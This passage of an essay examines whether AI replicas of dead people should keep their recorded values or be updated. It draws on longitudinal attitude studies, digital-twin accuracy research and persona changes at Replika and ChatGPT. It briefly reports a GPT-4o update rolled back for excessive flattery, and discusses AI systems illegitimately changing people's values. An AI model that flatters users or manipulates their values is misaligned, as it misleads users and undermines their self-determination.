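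The replica could then leave the question open. Yudkowsky wants his machine to stop and call a programmer, rather than guess, when spread and muddle are too great, and to wait for decisions that people have not yet made. A griefbot can easily say that the grandmother ate trout, had begun to doubt it and might have gone either way. Leaving the question open is harder for a replica that controls money, because not deciding may also have consequences. Since she will never make the decision herself, leaving it open in practice keeps her recorded view in force.

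Horne considers other ways to choose among ideal selves. One is to pick the self closest to the actual person, but closeness could mean preserving the most values, the strongest or the longest held. It is also odd to idealise people because their present views may be mistaken and then favour the version that changed least. Another is to let the ideal selves vote, but the answer would then depend on calculations so elaborate that people could seldom know what they had reason to do. Horne's own solution leaves the actual person free to choose which ideal self has authority. For Greenie, working out what to do is partly deciding who to be. The grandmother can no longer decide that, so unless she chose while alive, her relatives would be choosing which ideal version of her has authority.

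The word "reasonable" raises a further difficulty, because somebody must decide which paths count. We could use the grandmother's own standards, but they may be poor, since she might have refused to read anything by people who disagreed with her. We could instead use the standards she would have held after reflection, but we would first need to know which kind of reflection. Requiring that she would approve of the process afterwards doesn't help, because converts to a sect commonly say that it opened their eyes.

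Yudkowsky builds this loop into his definition, which says volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". He replies that nobody can start from nothing, and that the first procedure only has to be good enough to find a better one. That is a fair answer for a living person, who can object along the way, but in the grandmother's case someone else writes the first procedure and also judges the improvements.

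### A man who would have grown bitter

Predicted and idealised updates can start from the same archive and move in opposite directions. In one hypothetical case, a retired schoolteacher dies at sixty-four and leaves his savings to a fund for pupils too poor to go to university, with a replica of himself to choose among the applicants. He was very like his father and both his older brothers, who were generous until about seventy, when pain, deafness and loneliness made them suspicious of everyone.

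Updating the replica to what the man would have been like at eighty would probably make it bitter, and it would turn down most applicants as ungrateful. That may be an accurate prediction of him in old age, which a biographer might want.

But the teacher wrote in his diary that he dreaded turning into his father. An idealised update takes that dread into account, as Yudkowsky does with Fred's wish to hate nobody, and removes the effects of the loneliness and pain. The result is much like the man who died, so in this case the idealised replica is closer to the frozen one than to the predicted one.

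An idealised update would differ from the frozen version. If three of the pupils had lied about their families' incomes, he would have found out and demanded proof from later applicants, and the update should do the same. It should include a change of mind only if he could have cited the cause as a reason. He could have cited the fraud, but not an aching hip. Real cases will often be mixed, because a lonely man may look harder for fraud and then find some.

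If the diary said nothing about his father, the case for removing the bitterness would be much weaker. Some people see the distrust they develop late in life as something they learned from hard experience. An operator who deletes it without any sign that the person would have wanted this is applying the operator's own idea of a good old age. The mistake is easy to miss because relatives usually prefer the kinder version and are unlikely to complain.

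One advantage of predicted updates is that researchers can test the method on living people by forecasting their later views and waiting to see whether the forecasts hold. They can't test an idealised update this way, because there will never be a fully informed and patient version of the teacher to check it against. Even so, being able to predict that the teacher would have become bitter is a poor reason to let the replica act on that bitterness, since he feared it and died before he felt it.

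### Which changes could be the person's own

The teacher's case depends on what would have caused the change. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts on AI alignment, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. In the sequence, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new value is good.

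Ammann compares people who all come to love jazz. One was bored at a concert but suspected he was missing something, and spent weeks listening until he enjoyed it. Another joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. The first person directed the process himself and could have slowed or stopped it at any time, while the cult largely took that ability away from the second. A third watched whatever jazz videos a recommendation system suggested, and Ammann considers that case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

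By this standard, the predicted update in which the grandmother eats roast chicken because refusing it was awkward looks doubtful. Nobody would have coerced her, but she would not have been pursuing anything either. The teacher's slide into bitterness looks worse, since he dreaded it and might have been unable to stop it. Yet people also come to regard some changes they didn't direct as their own, such as those brought by grief or parenthood. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account, and it probably works better as a matter of degree than as a pass-or-fail test.

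Extrapolated volition is awkward to apply to the dead because nobody inside a simulation of the grandmother's reflection can stop it. The operator chooses the arguments and can keep running the simulation until she agrees, so her simulated consent adds nothing to the operator's authority. Evidence that she would have made a change herself has to come from her life. For example, if she wrote to a friend about her doubts and asked to borrow a book on whether fish feel pain, an update that follows up those doubts continues something she had begun, while one based on her grandson's liking for roast chicken does not.

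The other half of Ammann's claim, about preventing legitimate change, applies less here. The grandmother is dead, so freezing her replica doesn't stop her from growing. That concern matters more for a living person who keeps consulting a replica of their younger self and treats its answers as settled.

People can also be asked about such arguments while they are alive. While the grandmother was recording her archive, someone could have explained the argument about trout and hens to her, including where it might lead, and recorded her answer. If she had said that she understood the point and would go on eating trout, her replica would have had a record of her refusal and a reason to respect it.

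## The Bennington women: how much people's values change over fifty years

How quickly a frozen replica goes out of date depends on how much the person would have changed by living longer. Nobody can know this for the grandmother, but researchers have tracked living people's opinions for decades. One of the longest studies began after the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb took a job in 1934 at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont. The students came from privileged and often deeply conservative families, according to Converse's biographical memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb*. They arrived during the Depression, when radical reform was attracting wide interest.

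Newcomb invited every student at the college between 1935 and 1938 to take part, and scored their answers on a scale of political and economic progressivism. Students became more liberal as they went through college, whatever year they had entered. The change was greatest among those most involved in college life and most respected by their classmates. The average score could also have risen because conservative students dropped out, but Newcomb judged that this had not distorted the result.

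The average student moved to the left, but many resisted. *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), a page of seminar notes that also covers the 1991 book on Bennington by Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, reports that about 60 per cent of students with conservative parents stayed Republican.

Newcomb returned to the same women around 1960, when they were middle-aged, and published the results in *Persistence and change* (1967). Converse calls the stability of their views impressive and says it was as clear among women who had become liberal at college as among those who had arrived liberal. Newcomb and Duane Alwin were finishing another round of interviews when Newcomb died in 1984. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the plan was to telephone about 400 surviving participants and compare three points over some fifty years. Henry and Sears (2009) cite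 the resulting book as evidence that party identification, though not static, is one of the most stable attitudes in long-running surveys.

### What a stability coefficient measures

In another long study, Sears and Funk (1999) measured the stability of political views in 1,272 people surveyed four times between 1940 and 1977, from roughly age 30 to retirement. The respondents belonged to the Terman study, which followed people of high measured intelligence. For party and ideology, the stability coefficient was about 0.80 from one survey to the next and 0.65 over the full 37 years.

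A stability coefficient is the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. It is near 1 if people who were more liberal than their peers still are, by similar margins, and near 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones. It doesn't measure a shift that everyone shares. If three women score 20, 40 and 60 on a scale of liberalism and later score 50, 70 and 90, the coefficient is exactly 1, although each has moved thirty points.

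A correlation of 0.65 still leaves considerable uncertainty about any one person. If a woman at 30 is more liberal than average by one standard deviation, a common unit of spread, the best forecast is that at 67 she will be more liberal than average by 0.65 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, she has about a one in five chance of being more conservative than average by then.

If every change between surveys had lasted, and later changes had been independent of earlier ones, a coefficient of 0.80 across each of the three gaps would compound to about 0.51 over the whole period. The actual figure is higher, probably because some people moved away from their usual view and came back, and because some of the apparent movement was measurement error.

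People's views can also stay highly stable because nothing challenged them. Sears made this point in 1990, and the Terman respondents lived through a period when the American party system was fairly steady. The grandmother's lifelong refusal of meat shows that she kept her view under the pressures she met, but it is weaker evidence of how she would have responded to forty years of new ones.

### Lasting changes and passing answers

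Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested directly whether adults' changes last. They used the General Social Survey, a large American survey that between 2006 and 2014 interviewed groups of adults three times over four years. They compared two accounts of how someone answers the same question again:

- Active updating: the new answer is the previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since, so changes carry forward.
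- Settled dispositions: each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary disturbance, so changes fade.

If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they have a settled baseline, the first two should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

predicted third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer],

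where α is a constant, β measures how consistent people are and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate more lasting change.

For example, 2,259 people said in each of three interviews whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first two interviews, 257 changed their answer. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given their new answer again in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample. Yet φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the others.

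Vaisey and Kiley examined 183 survey items and found no sign of updating in about 40 per cent of them. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), they applied a different statistical method to the same items, analysing each group of respondents separately. The settled account fitted better in 71 per cent of these analyses and the updating account in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. The updating account fitted better in every group for only three items: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. Objects and social habits help to make such changes last, whereas an opinion can revert without anyone noticing.

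Four years is a short period from which to judge how much people change over fifty. If 1 per cent of people made a lasting change every two years, at random and at a steady rate, about 22 per cent would have done so after half a century. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running surveys and finds that lasting change does occur, but is small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* finds much the same in 609 items from five countries. It also finds that change is less common among American college graduates than among other Americans, so the Bennington women may have changed less than most people.

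People change more at some ages than at others. Krosnick and Alwin's *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989) used American election surveys to test whether people become gradually more resistant to change throughout life, or are impressionable until early adulthood and then settle quickly. The data supported the second hypothesis. Kiley and Vaisey's results are more mixed. Lasting change in political ideology disappeared after age 30, but most questions on which people updated showed no consistent difference by age. Older people updated more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to think about until later.

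### Basic values, and what people expect of themselves

Most of these surveys ask about parties and policies rather than basic values. Psychologists often measure basic values with Shalom Schwartz's scheme, in which people rate the importance of broad goals such as security, tradition, achievement and concern for others. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, reports on a large study in which personal values differed predictably with age, and narrowly defined values revealed more about someone's stage of life than broad ones did.

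Differences between age groups may not show how people change as they age, because people of 70 were also born in a different era from people of 20. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) shows this with personality data from a long-running German survey. The youngest and oldest generations differed in openness to experience by about 0.7 standard deviations, but the same individuals typically changed by only 0.1 or 0.2 between surveys. Aging a replica by making it resemble today's 70-year-olds could therefore give it another generation's values.

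People may also misjudge how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion* (2013), asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change over the next. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in future. Quoidbach and colleagues explained in 2020 that the test compared the predictions of people at one age with the memories of people ten years older.

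This evidence is weak because it relies on people's memories of how much they changed. If 28-year-olds predict two points of change and 38-year-olds remember four, the younger group may have predicted too little, or the older group may have exaggerated. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study had no data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues also recruited most participants through the website of a French television show, so the sample may not represent people in general. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, studied Americans whom researchers had followed over time and found that most had predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or had expected too much change. But life satisfaction is not a value, so this result doesn't show whether people underestimate changes in their values.

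A newer comparison doesn't rely on memory. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between ages 15 and 90, then estimated the actual changes from eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants. People rated personality traits as changing less than almost anything else, but the surveys showed them changing about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and often more. According to Silicon Canals, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations over those 75 years and conscientiousness rose by 0.48. These findings concern traits, and the respondents were judging people in general, so the study doesn't establish that individuals fail to foresee changes in their own values. It is still a reason for caution when someone asks for a frozen replica because they are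 sure they have finished changing.

### How Americans came to accept same-sex marriage

Public opinion in a country can change without anyone changing their mind, if older people who held the old view die and younger people with a different view reach adulthood. Suppose support for same-sex marriage rises from 40 to 60 per cent in a country of 100 adults. In that time, 15 adults die, including 3 supporters, and 15 people come of age, including 12 supporters. This replacement accounts for 9 of the 20 points. The other 11 must come from the 85 people who were adults throughout, among whom the number of supporters rose from 37 to 48.

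The figures are invented, but both processes have occurred in America. Kiley and Vaisey expected to find individual change on gay rights because Barack Obama, other Democratic leaders and some Republican leaders endorsed same-sex marriage during their study. They found lasting change in the answers to all six of their questions about gay rights. They concluded that many individuals had changed their minds about same-sex marriage, whereas the shift on legalising marijuana had come mainly from generational replacement.

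Their method is better at detecting that some people changed than at counting them. A few people making large, lasting changes can raise φ even if most people are only fluctuating. The method can also miss change, because a movement that raised everybody's support equally would change the constant α but not φ. For same-sex marriage, the result is good evidence against pure generational replacement, but it doesn't show how much of the national shift came from individuals changing their views.

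Counting the people who changed is hard even with repeated interviews. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change*, break an average shift into three parts: how many people changed, how far they moved, and how one-sided the movement was. They examined support for legalising marijuana, which rose from roughly 35 per cent in 2006 to nearly 60 per cent in less than ten years. They ran a million simulations combining these parts in different ways and kept the 911 that closely matched the survey answers. Most of the people who changed had moved towards legalisation, but small movements by many people fitted the data about as well as large movements by a few.

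They then simulated surveys in which they knew who had really changed, and tried to identify those people from their answers. In the typical simulation, they found 43 per cent of the people whose views on marijuana had changed and 36 per cent of those whose views on abortion had. They found 61 per cent for spending on immigration control, where the simulated survey had 17 rounds instead of three. The conditions were favourable because the researchers already knew how many people had changed and in which directions.

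### A replica frozen at 25, 50 or 75

An American woman born in 1940 might oppose same-sex marriage for most of her life and come to support it in her early seventies. A replica of her frozen in 1965, at 25, might have no recorded view on the subject, so the underlying model would supply one. The replica could also preserve political views she was still forming, and it would lack what she later learned from caring for her parents. It would also tend to be more outgoing than she was in her seventies, though this is far from certain.

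A replica frozen at 50 would probably get her party and general outlook right. But it would tell a granddaughter in 2015 that two women should not marry, when the living woman would have been glad to come to the wedding. A replica frozen at 75 would avoid that mistake but could make a similar one on whatever question divides the country after her death. Her husband, who knew her at 25, might also barely recognise its personality. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compared people's patterns of high and low personality traits fifty years apart and found a correlation of only 0.37. For the part of the pattern that set someone apart from the average person, the correlation was 0.17.

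If people's answers mostly fluctuate around a settled view, it is better to freeze the average of several dated answers than the last one recorded. The last answer is better when there is evidence that a change lasted, such as a woman repeating her new view for years or acting on it by joining a group.

Suppose she had died in 1990, and her family wanted to update her replica in 2015 because the country had changed. In the invented example, 48 of the adults who lived through the whole period began as opponents of same-sex marriage. If no supporters became opponents, 11 of the 48 became supporters and 37 did not. Most of the country now supports same-sex marriage, but about three-quarters of those original opponents still don't, so switching her replica to the majority view would probably misrepresent her. The national average can't show which group she would have joined, just as nobody could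 tell from Bennington's move to the left which daughters of Republicans would stay Republican. Details from her own life might improve the guess, for example if she had softened towards a gay friend.

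## Interview-based replicas: how well a model copies a person and forecasts change

A family deciding whether to update a replica would want to know how closely it matched the person at the start, and how well anyone can predict what the person would have come to think. Nobody can check either after the person dies, so the evidence comes from replicas of living people, who can answer the same questions as their copies.

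For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans who resembled the national population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. It followed a script about people's life stories and views on current issues, which sociologists had written for an earlier project, and wrote its own follow-up questions based on the answers. To make each replica, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate the person.

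The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for money and took part in five experiments. The replicas completed the same tasks. Two weeks later the participants repeated the tasks, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

On the survey questions, the replicas matched participants' original answers 68.85 per cent of the time, while the participants matched their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time when asked again. The ratio of these figures, 0.85, is the basis for the claim that the replicas were 85 per cent as accurate as the people they copied. Replicas given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview clearly helped on these questions. In the economic games, the interview replicas came no closer to people's choices than the demographic ones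 did.

In a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and got a similar result from the interviews, 69.4 per cent before scaling. They also found that the transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relied on what it had learned about people in general. A box of letters never meant as an archive would probably cover less.

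### What the two-week comparison measures

Dividing a replica's accuracy by people's own consistency makes some sense, because missing an answer that the person changed within two weeks is weak evidence of a flaw in the replica. But the scaled score can make a poor replica look good.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds and built a digital twin of each from their answers to several hundred questions. The twins scored 71.72 per cent on questions that were not used to build them. The participants scored 81.72 per cent when they answered the same questions again, so the twins reached about 88 per cent of human consistency. However, random guessing scored 59.17 per cent, or about 72 per cent of human consistency, because many questions had only two options and the scoring gave partial credit for near misses.

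It is more informative to ask how far a replica gets from guessing towards the person's own consistency. For these twins the answer is

(71.72 − 59.17) ÷ (81.72 − 59.17) = 0.56.

The same calculation gives 0.77 for the 2024 interview replicas, because their questions had more options and a guess would have been right only 27 per cent of the time.

A replica can also match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so a scaled accuracy of 1 doesn't mean a perfect copy. Suppose a woman has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives it only 90 per cent of the time, because she sometimes misreads or hurries. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A replica that always gave her settled view would match her first answer 90 per cent of the time, for a scaled accuracy of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

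Two weeks is also too short to reveal the changes that matter for a replica meant to last decades. A replica that scored 1 when its subject was sixty could be badly out of date by the time she was eighty.

### Questions nobody had asked before

The grandmother's replica has to deal with chicken grown in a tank, which she may never have discussed. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study of the *Twin-2K-500* twins, comes closer to this situation. The researchers invited the original participants to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and then asked the twins the same questions.

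| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 when the twin's answer is identical to the person's and 0 when the two are at opposite ends of the scale. Adding hundreds of personal answers to a few demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did help the twins rank people. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might give 3 for both, while the full twins give 3 and 5. Both methods are off by a point for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. The right order may be all a social scientist needs, but a family asking one replica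 one question needs the answer itself to be right.

The two research groups disagree about whether such systems capture individuals. Peng and colleagues found that the digital twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Park and colleagues, in the later version of their paper, found the opposite for replicas built from both interviews and survey answers. These replicas matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the uninformed model 64 per cent of the time, while people matched themselves 80 per cent of the time.

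The type of question probably explains much of this. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard survey from interviews and survey answers that covered related ground, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new material. The age of the models doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues did no better with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If the type of question is the reason, a replica will be less reliable the further a question is from what the person discussed, and a family is likely to raise new matters decades later.

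The errors also tend to go in particular directions. Toubia and colleagues asked about a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it and a vaccine that itself kills 5 per cent. About 45 per cent of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. About 45 per cent of the people supported more deportations, while 74 per cent of the twins opposed them. In the later studies, the twins were less accurate for people with little education, low incomes or political views far from the centre.

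### Predicting values from other values

Most of these tests mix values with habits, personality and reasoning. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) focused on values. They turned about 93,000 people's World Values Survey answers into plain statements, for example that the person does not believe in life after death. They gave a model up to 200 of one person's statements and asked it to pick that person's position on 39 other questions.

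In the easier version of the task, which grouped the possible answers into broad positions, GPT-4o was right 63.5 per cent of the time when given 200 of a person's own statements, and 60.3 per cent when given only demographic facts. Always choosing the most common answer in the worldwide survey, which requires no information about the person, was slightly more accurate, at 65.0 per cent.

The statements did contain useful information. Jiang and colleagues predicted a person's answers correctly 73.7 per cent of the time by taking a majority vote among the respondents whose statements most resembled that person's. A small language model they trained on the survey reached 74.7 per cent. GPT-4o is now old, and current models may use the statements better. Still, anyone selling a replica as a guide to someone's values should have to show that it is more accurate than guessing the most common answer.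 The success of the matching rule is also a little awkward for replicas, because it means that a good way to fill a gap in what is known about one person's values is to use other people's answers.

Most archives will consist of messages rather than survey answers. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat casually with a bot over several weeks, sending about 160 messages each on average. A model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's basic values. The predictions matched the participants' own answers moderately well, but overestimated how much they valued independence of thought and action and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

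One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the system would base its impression of her on that. The system may have misjudged how much participants valued tradition for a similar reason. If a woman went to church every Sunday for fifty years but never mentioned it in a text message, a replica built from her phone would already be too secular when she died.

When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire to the one the model had inferred. Yet 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Participants also rated answers that a model had written in their name, on a scale where 100 means "very much like me". Answers based on their chats averaged 77, and answers from a deliberately opposite character averaged 35. Yun and colleagues caution that such ratings measure what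 people perceive, and a persuasive explanation can raise them without making the replica more accurate. Relatives judging a dead person's replica could be swayed in the same way, and would have no questionnaire to compare the replica with.

### Testing a replica against later answers

Researchers could test an updated replica by giving a model someone's answers from one date, having it forecast that person's answers to the same questions years later, and comparing its errors with those from assuming the answers stayed the same. Nobody seems to have published such a test for personal values.

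Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built replicas of people in a Dutch panel that surveys the same members repeatedly. They used answers given before 2023 to build the replicas and checked them against answers from 2023 onwards. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of the later answers on the panel's regular questionnaires when it had no personal information, and 53.1 per cent when it had background facts, a summary of the person's earlier answers and a selection of the most relevant ones. The replicas did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst for people with unusual patterns of answers.

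But the later questions differed from the earlier ones, so when a replica got one wrong, Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the person had changed or the replica had been wrong about their view from the start. The study therefore measures how well a frozen replica answers new questions, but does not show whether an update would have improved it.

Other researchers have forecast changes in groups. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trained models on earlier rounds of the World Values Survey and on major events, then had them predict how groups in China and the United States would answer the next round. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models' estimates of national values with survey results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. It found that a model can describe how countries differ at one moment and still be a poor guide to how each has changed. This is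 a reason to use surveys, where they exist, rather than a model to learn how opinion has moved since a person died.

A further problem with individual forecasts is that a replica may appear to change its mind by chance. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that real people, asked twice in ten days, moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1 per cent of cases. The standard kinds of simulated respondent, run on one underlying model, did so in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases, although nothing had happened between the two answers. An operator who ran a forecast only once might mistake such a switch for a predicted change of mind.

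The closest thing to a direct comparison of frozen and updated replicas is a study of economic confidence over eight weeks. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,034 American adults about their finances and the economy in September, October and November 2026. Each simulated person began with the real person's September answers. A language model compared summaries of the news four weeks apart and predicted whether that person would feel better or worse about each question. Because people tend to repeat their earlier answers, the simulation usually gave an answer only about a 30 per cent chance of changing, even when the model predicted a large shift. The forecasts used none of the later answers.

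Leaving everyone's September answers unchanged gave a typical error of 29.10 points on the confidence index. The model's updates reduced it to 27.72, and a simple statistical rule that moved unusually high or low scores back towards the average reduced it to 25.14. The last comparison is somewhat unfair, because Lin and colleagues fitted that rule to other participants' November answers. But it suggests that much of the error in the frozen version came from treating one day's answers as more exact than they were.

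The model predicted changes in groups much better than changes in individuals. During those weeks, Democrats won control of Congress and share prices fell. Across 14 comparisons between groups, such as Democrats with Republicans and shareholders with everyone else, the predicted and actual changes in the gap had a correlation of 0.93. For individuals, the correlation was 0.089 after allowing for each person's starting point. It was close to zero in the quiet first month and among people who rarely followed economic news. Adding psychological information to the prompts lowered the overall correlation for individuals to 0.040, so a more detailed archive doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

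Confidence in the economy is supposed to respond to news, while people's moral views change more slowly and for other reasons, so the result doesn't show whether a model could forecast a woman's views on fish over forty years. So far, models' ability to predict how an individual's values will change is largely untested.

### When an update beats a frozen replica

We can calculate how good a forecast would have to be. Suppose a replica starts as a perfect copy of a person, and we score one of that person's values on a scale, such as the weight they give to animals' suffering. Between the recording and some later date, the person's score would have changed by m + u, where m is the average change among comparable people and u is the part peculiar to this person, which averages zero across the group.

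If the operator moves the replica by a forecast shift f, it will differ from the person by m + u − f. Squaring this gap and averaging over the group gives

mean squared error = (m − f)² + σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of u. Freezing the replica means setting f to 0. With m = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, the results are:

| Forecast shift f | Error from the shared shift | Error from personal differences | Mean squared error |
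|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| −0.3 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Personal differences add 0.25 whatever the operator does. Updating therefore does better than freezing, on average, if the forecast is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the real shift. If the forecast is exactly twice the size, as in the last row, they do equally well.

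For groups, the forecasts of economic confidence would have met this encouragingly loose requirement. Lin and colleagues predicted that Democrats' confidence would rise by 18.3 points relative to Republicans', and it rose by 11.2. The forecast was much too high but closer than predicting no change. Of the forecasts for the four other gaps that changed significantly, two were too large and two too small, but all were closer than predicting no change.

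In the table, an update in the right direction lowers the error by 0.15, while one in the wrong direction raises it by 0.33. If an operator always moves the replica by 0.3, the updates therefore help on average only if the direction is right more than 69 per cent of the time. With updates half that size, the threshold is 59 per cent, so an operator who is unsure of the direction should make a smaller update.

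An update that helps on average will still make the replica worse for some people. If individual movements follow a bell curve, the 0.3 update does this for about 31 per cent of the group, those who would have moved by less than 0.15 or in the opposite direction. To avoid this, the operator would have to predict u, which current methods can barely do. A forecast that correlated with u at 0.089, the figure for economic confidence, would reduce the 0.25 in the table to about 0.248. Even a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to 0.19.

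The assumption of a perfect starting copy also matters. A consistent lean in the copy affects the choice, whereas random errors don't because they add the same amount to every row. Suppose the underlying model learned from recent writing and has already pushed the replica 0.4 in the direction society was moving. The supposedly frozen replica then has an error of only 0.25, and updating it by a further 0.3 raises the error to 0.34. An operator should check for such a lean before adding any shift, given how far the twins leaned towards their model's views on deportation and vaccines.

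On a yes-or-no question, such as whether two women should be allowed to marry, a replica can't shift its answer by 0.3. An operator with no other information should update the answer only if more than half of comparable people changed theirs. In the invented example of same-sex marriage, only 11 of the 48 original opponents did. Alternatively, the replica can give the recorded answer and add that about a quarter of people who shared it later changed their minds.

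The calculation also uses whatever the person would have come to think as its target, so matching the retired schoolteacher's predicted bitterness would count as a success. It therefore can't guide an idealised update.

For a predicted update, the operator may not need to forecast m while people of the same age and outlook as the person are still alive, because a survey that follows them can measure how far they have moved. This works best in the early years, when the person would have changed least. By 2066, when the grandmother would have been 110, almost nobody her age will be left to survey.

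## Replika's 2023 update and long-conversation tests: change that nobody chose

A replica can change even when its archive stays the same. Users of Replika, a companion app, saw their companions' personas change abruptly in February 2023 when the company altered its software.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Users without a paid subscription, who never had the roleplay feature, apparently noticed changes in their companions' personalities too. In March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

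De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. In 60, the writer blamed changes in the companion, and in 40 the writer described losing the companion altogether.

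Forum posts come from people upset enough to write, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, out of 100. The average was 8 if the companion behaved as before and 51 if it turned cold. An option to go back to the earlier version lowered the second score only to 39. In another experiment, better language skills also raised users' sense that the companion was no longer the same, from 18 to 46.

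Replika had withdrawn a feature, but in August 2025 OpenAI replaced a whole model, switching ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest that followed. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work and other tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how most users felt.

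OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release. The timeline in Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) shows that the model also changed before it was retired. OpenAI had rolled back one update because it made GPT-4o too flattering. By September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Developers could request dated versions of GPT-4o, but the newest was from November 2024, so a family that had built a replica on a later version could not have kept it. An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep it, but would have to maintain ageing software for decades.

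Rui and the Replika companions did not represent real people, so there is no archive to compare them with, and the complaints are not evidence that fidelity fell. Users may even have been wrong about what had changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of the models, concluded that empathy was not what had changed. The two episodes do show that a company can change a persona overnight while keeping its name and app, and that regular users may no longer recognise it. Users' reactions would be an unreliable way to detect changes in a replica of a real person. A widow might notice at once that her husband's replica had stopped making his jokes, but miss a change in its advice about his money.

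### How personas slip during a conversation

A replica can also change while the underlying model stays the same. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French." After each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and checked whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, compliance fell significantly within eight rounds. The chatbots also began to follow the instructions given to the other speaker. If a grandmother's replica did the same, it might start to favor roast chicken after her grandson argued for it all evening.

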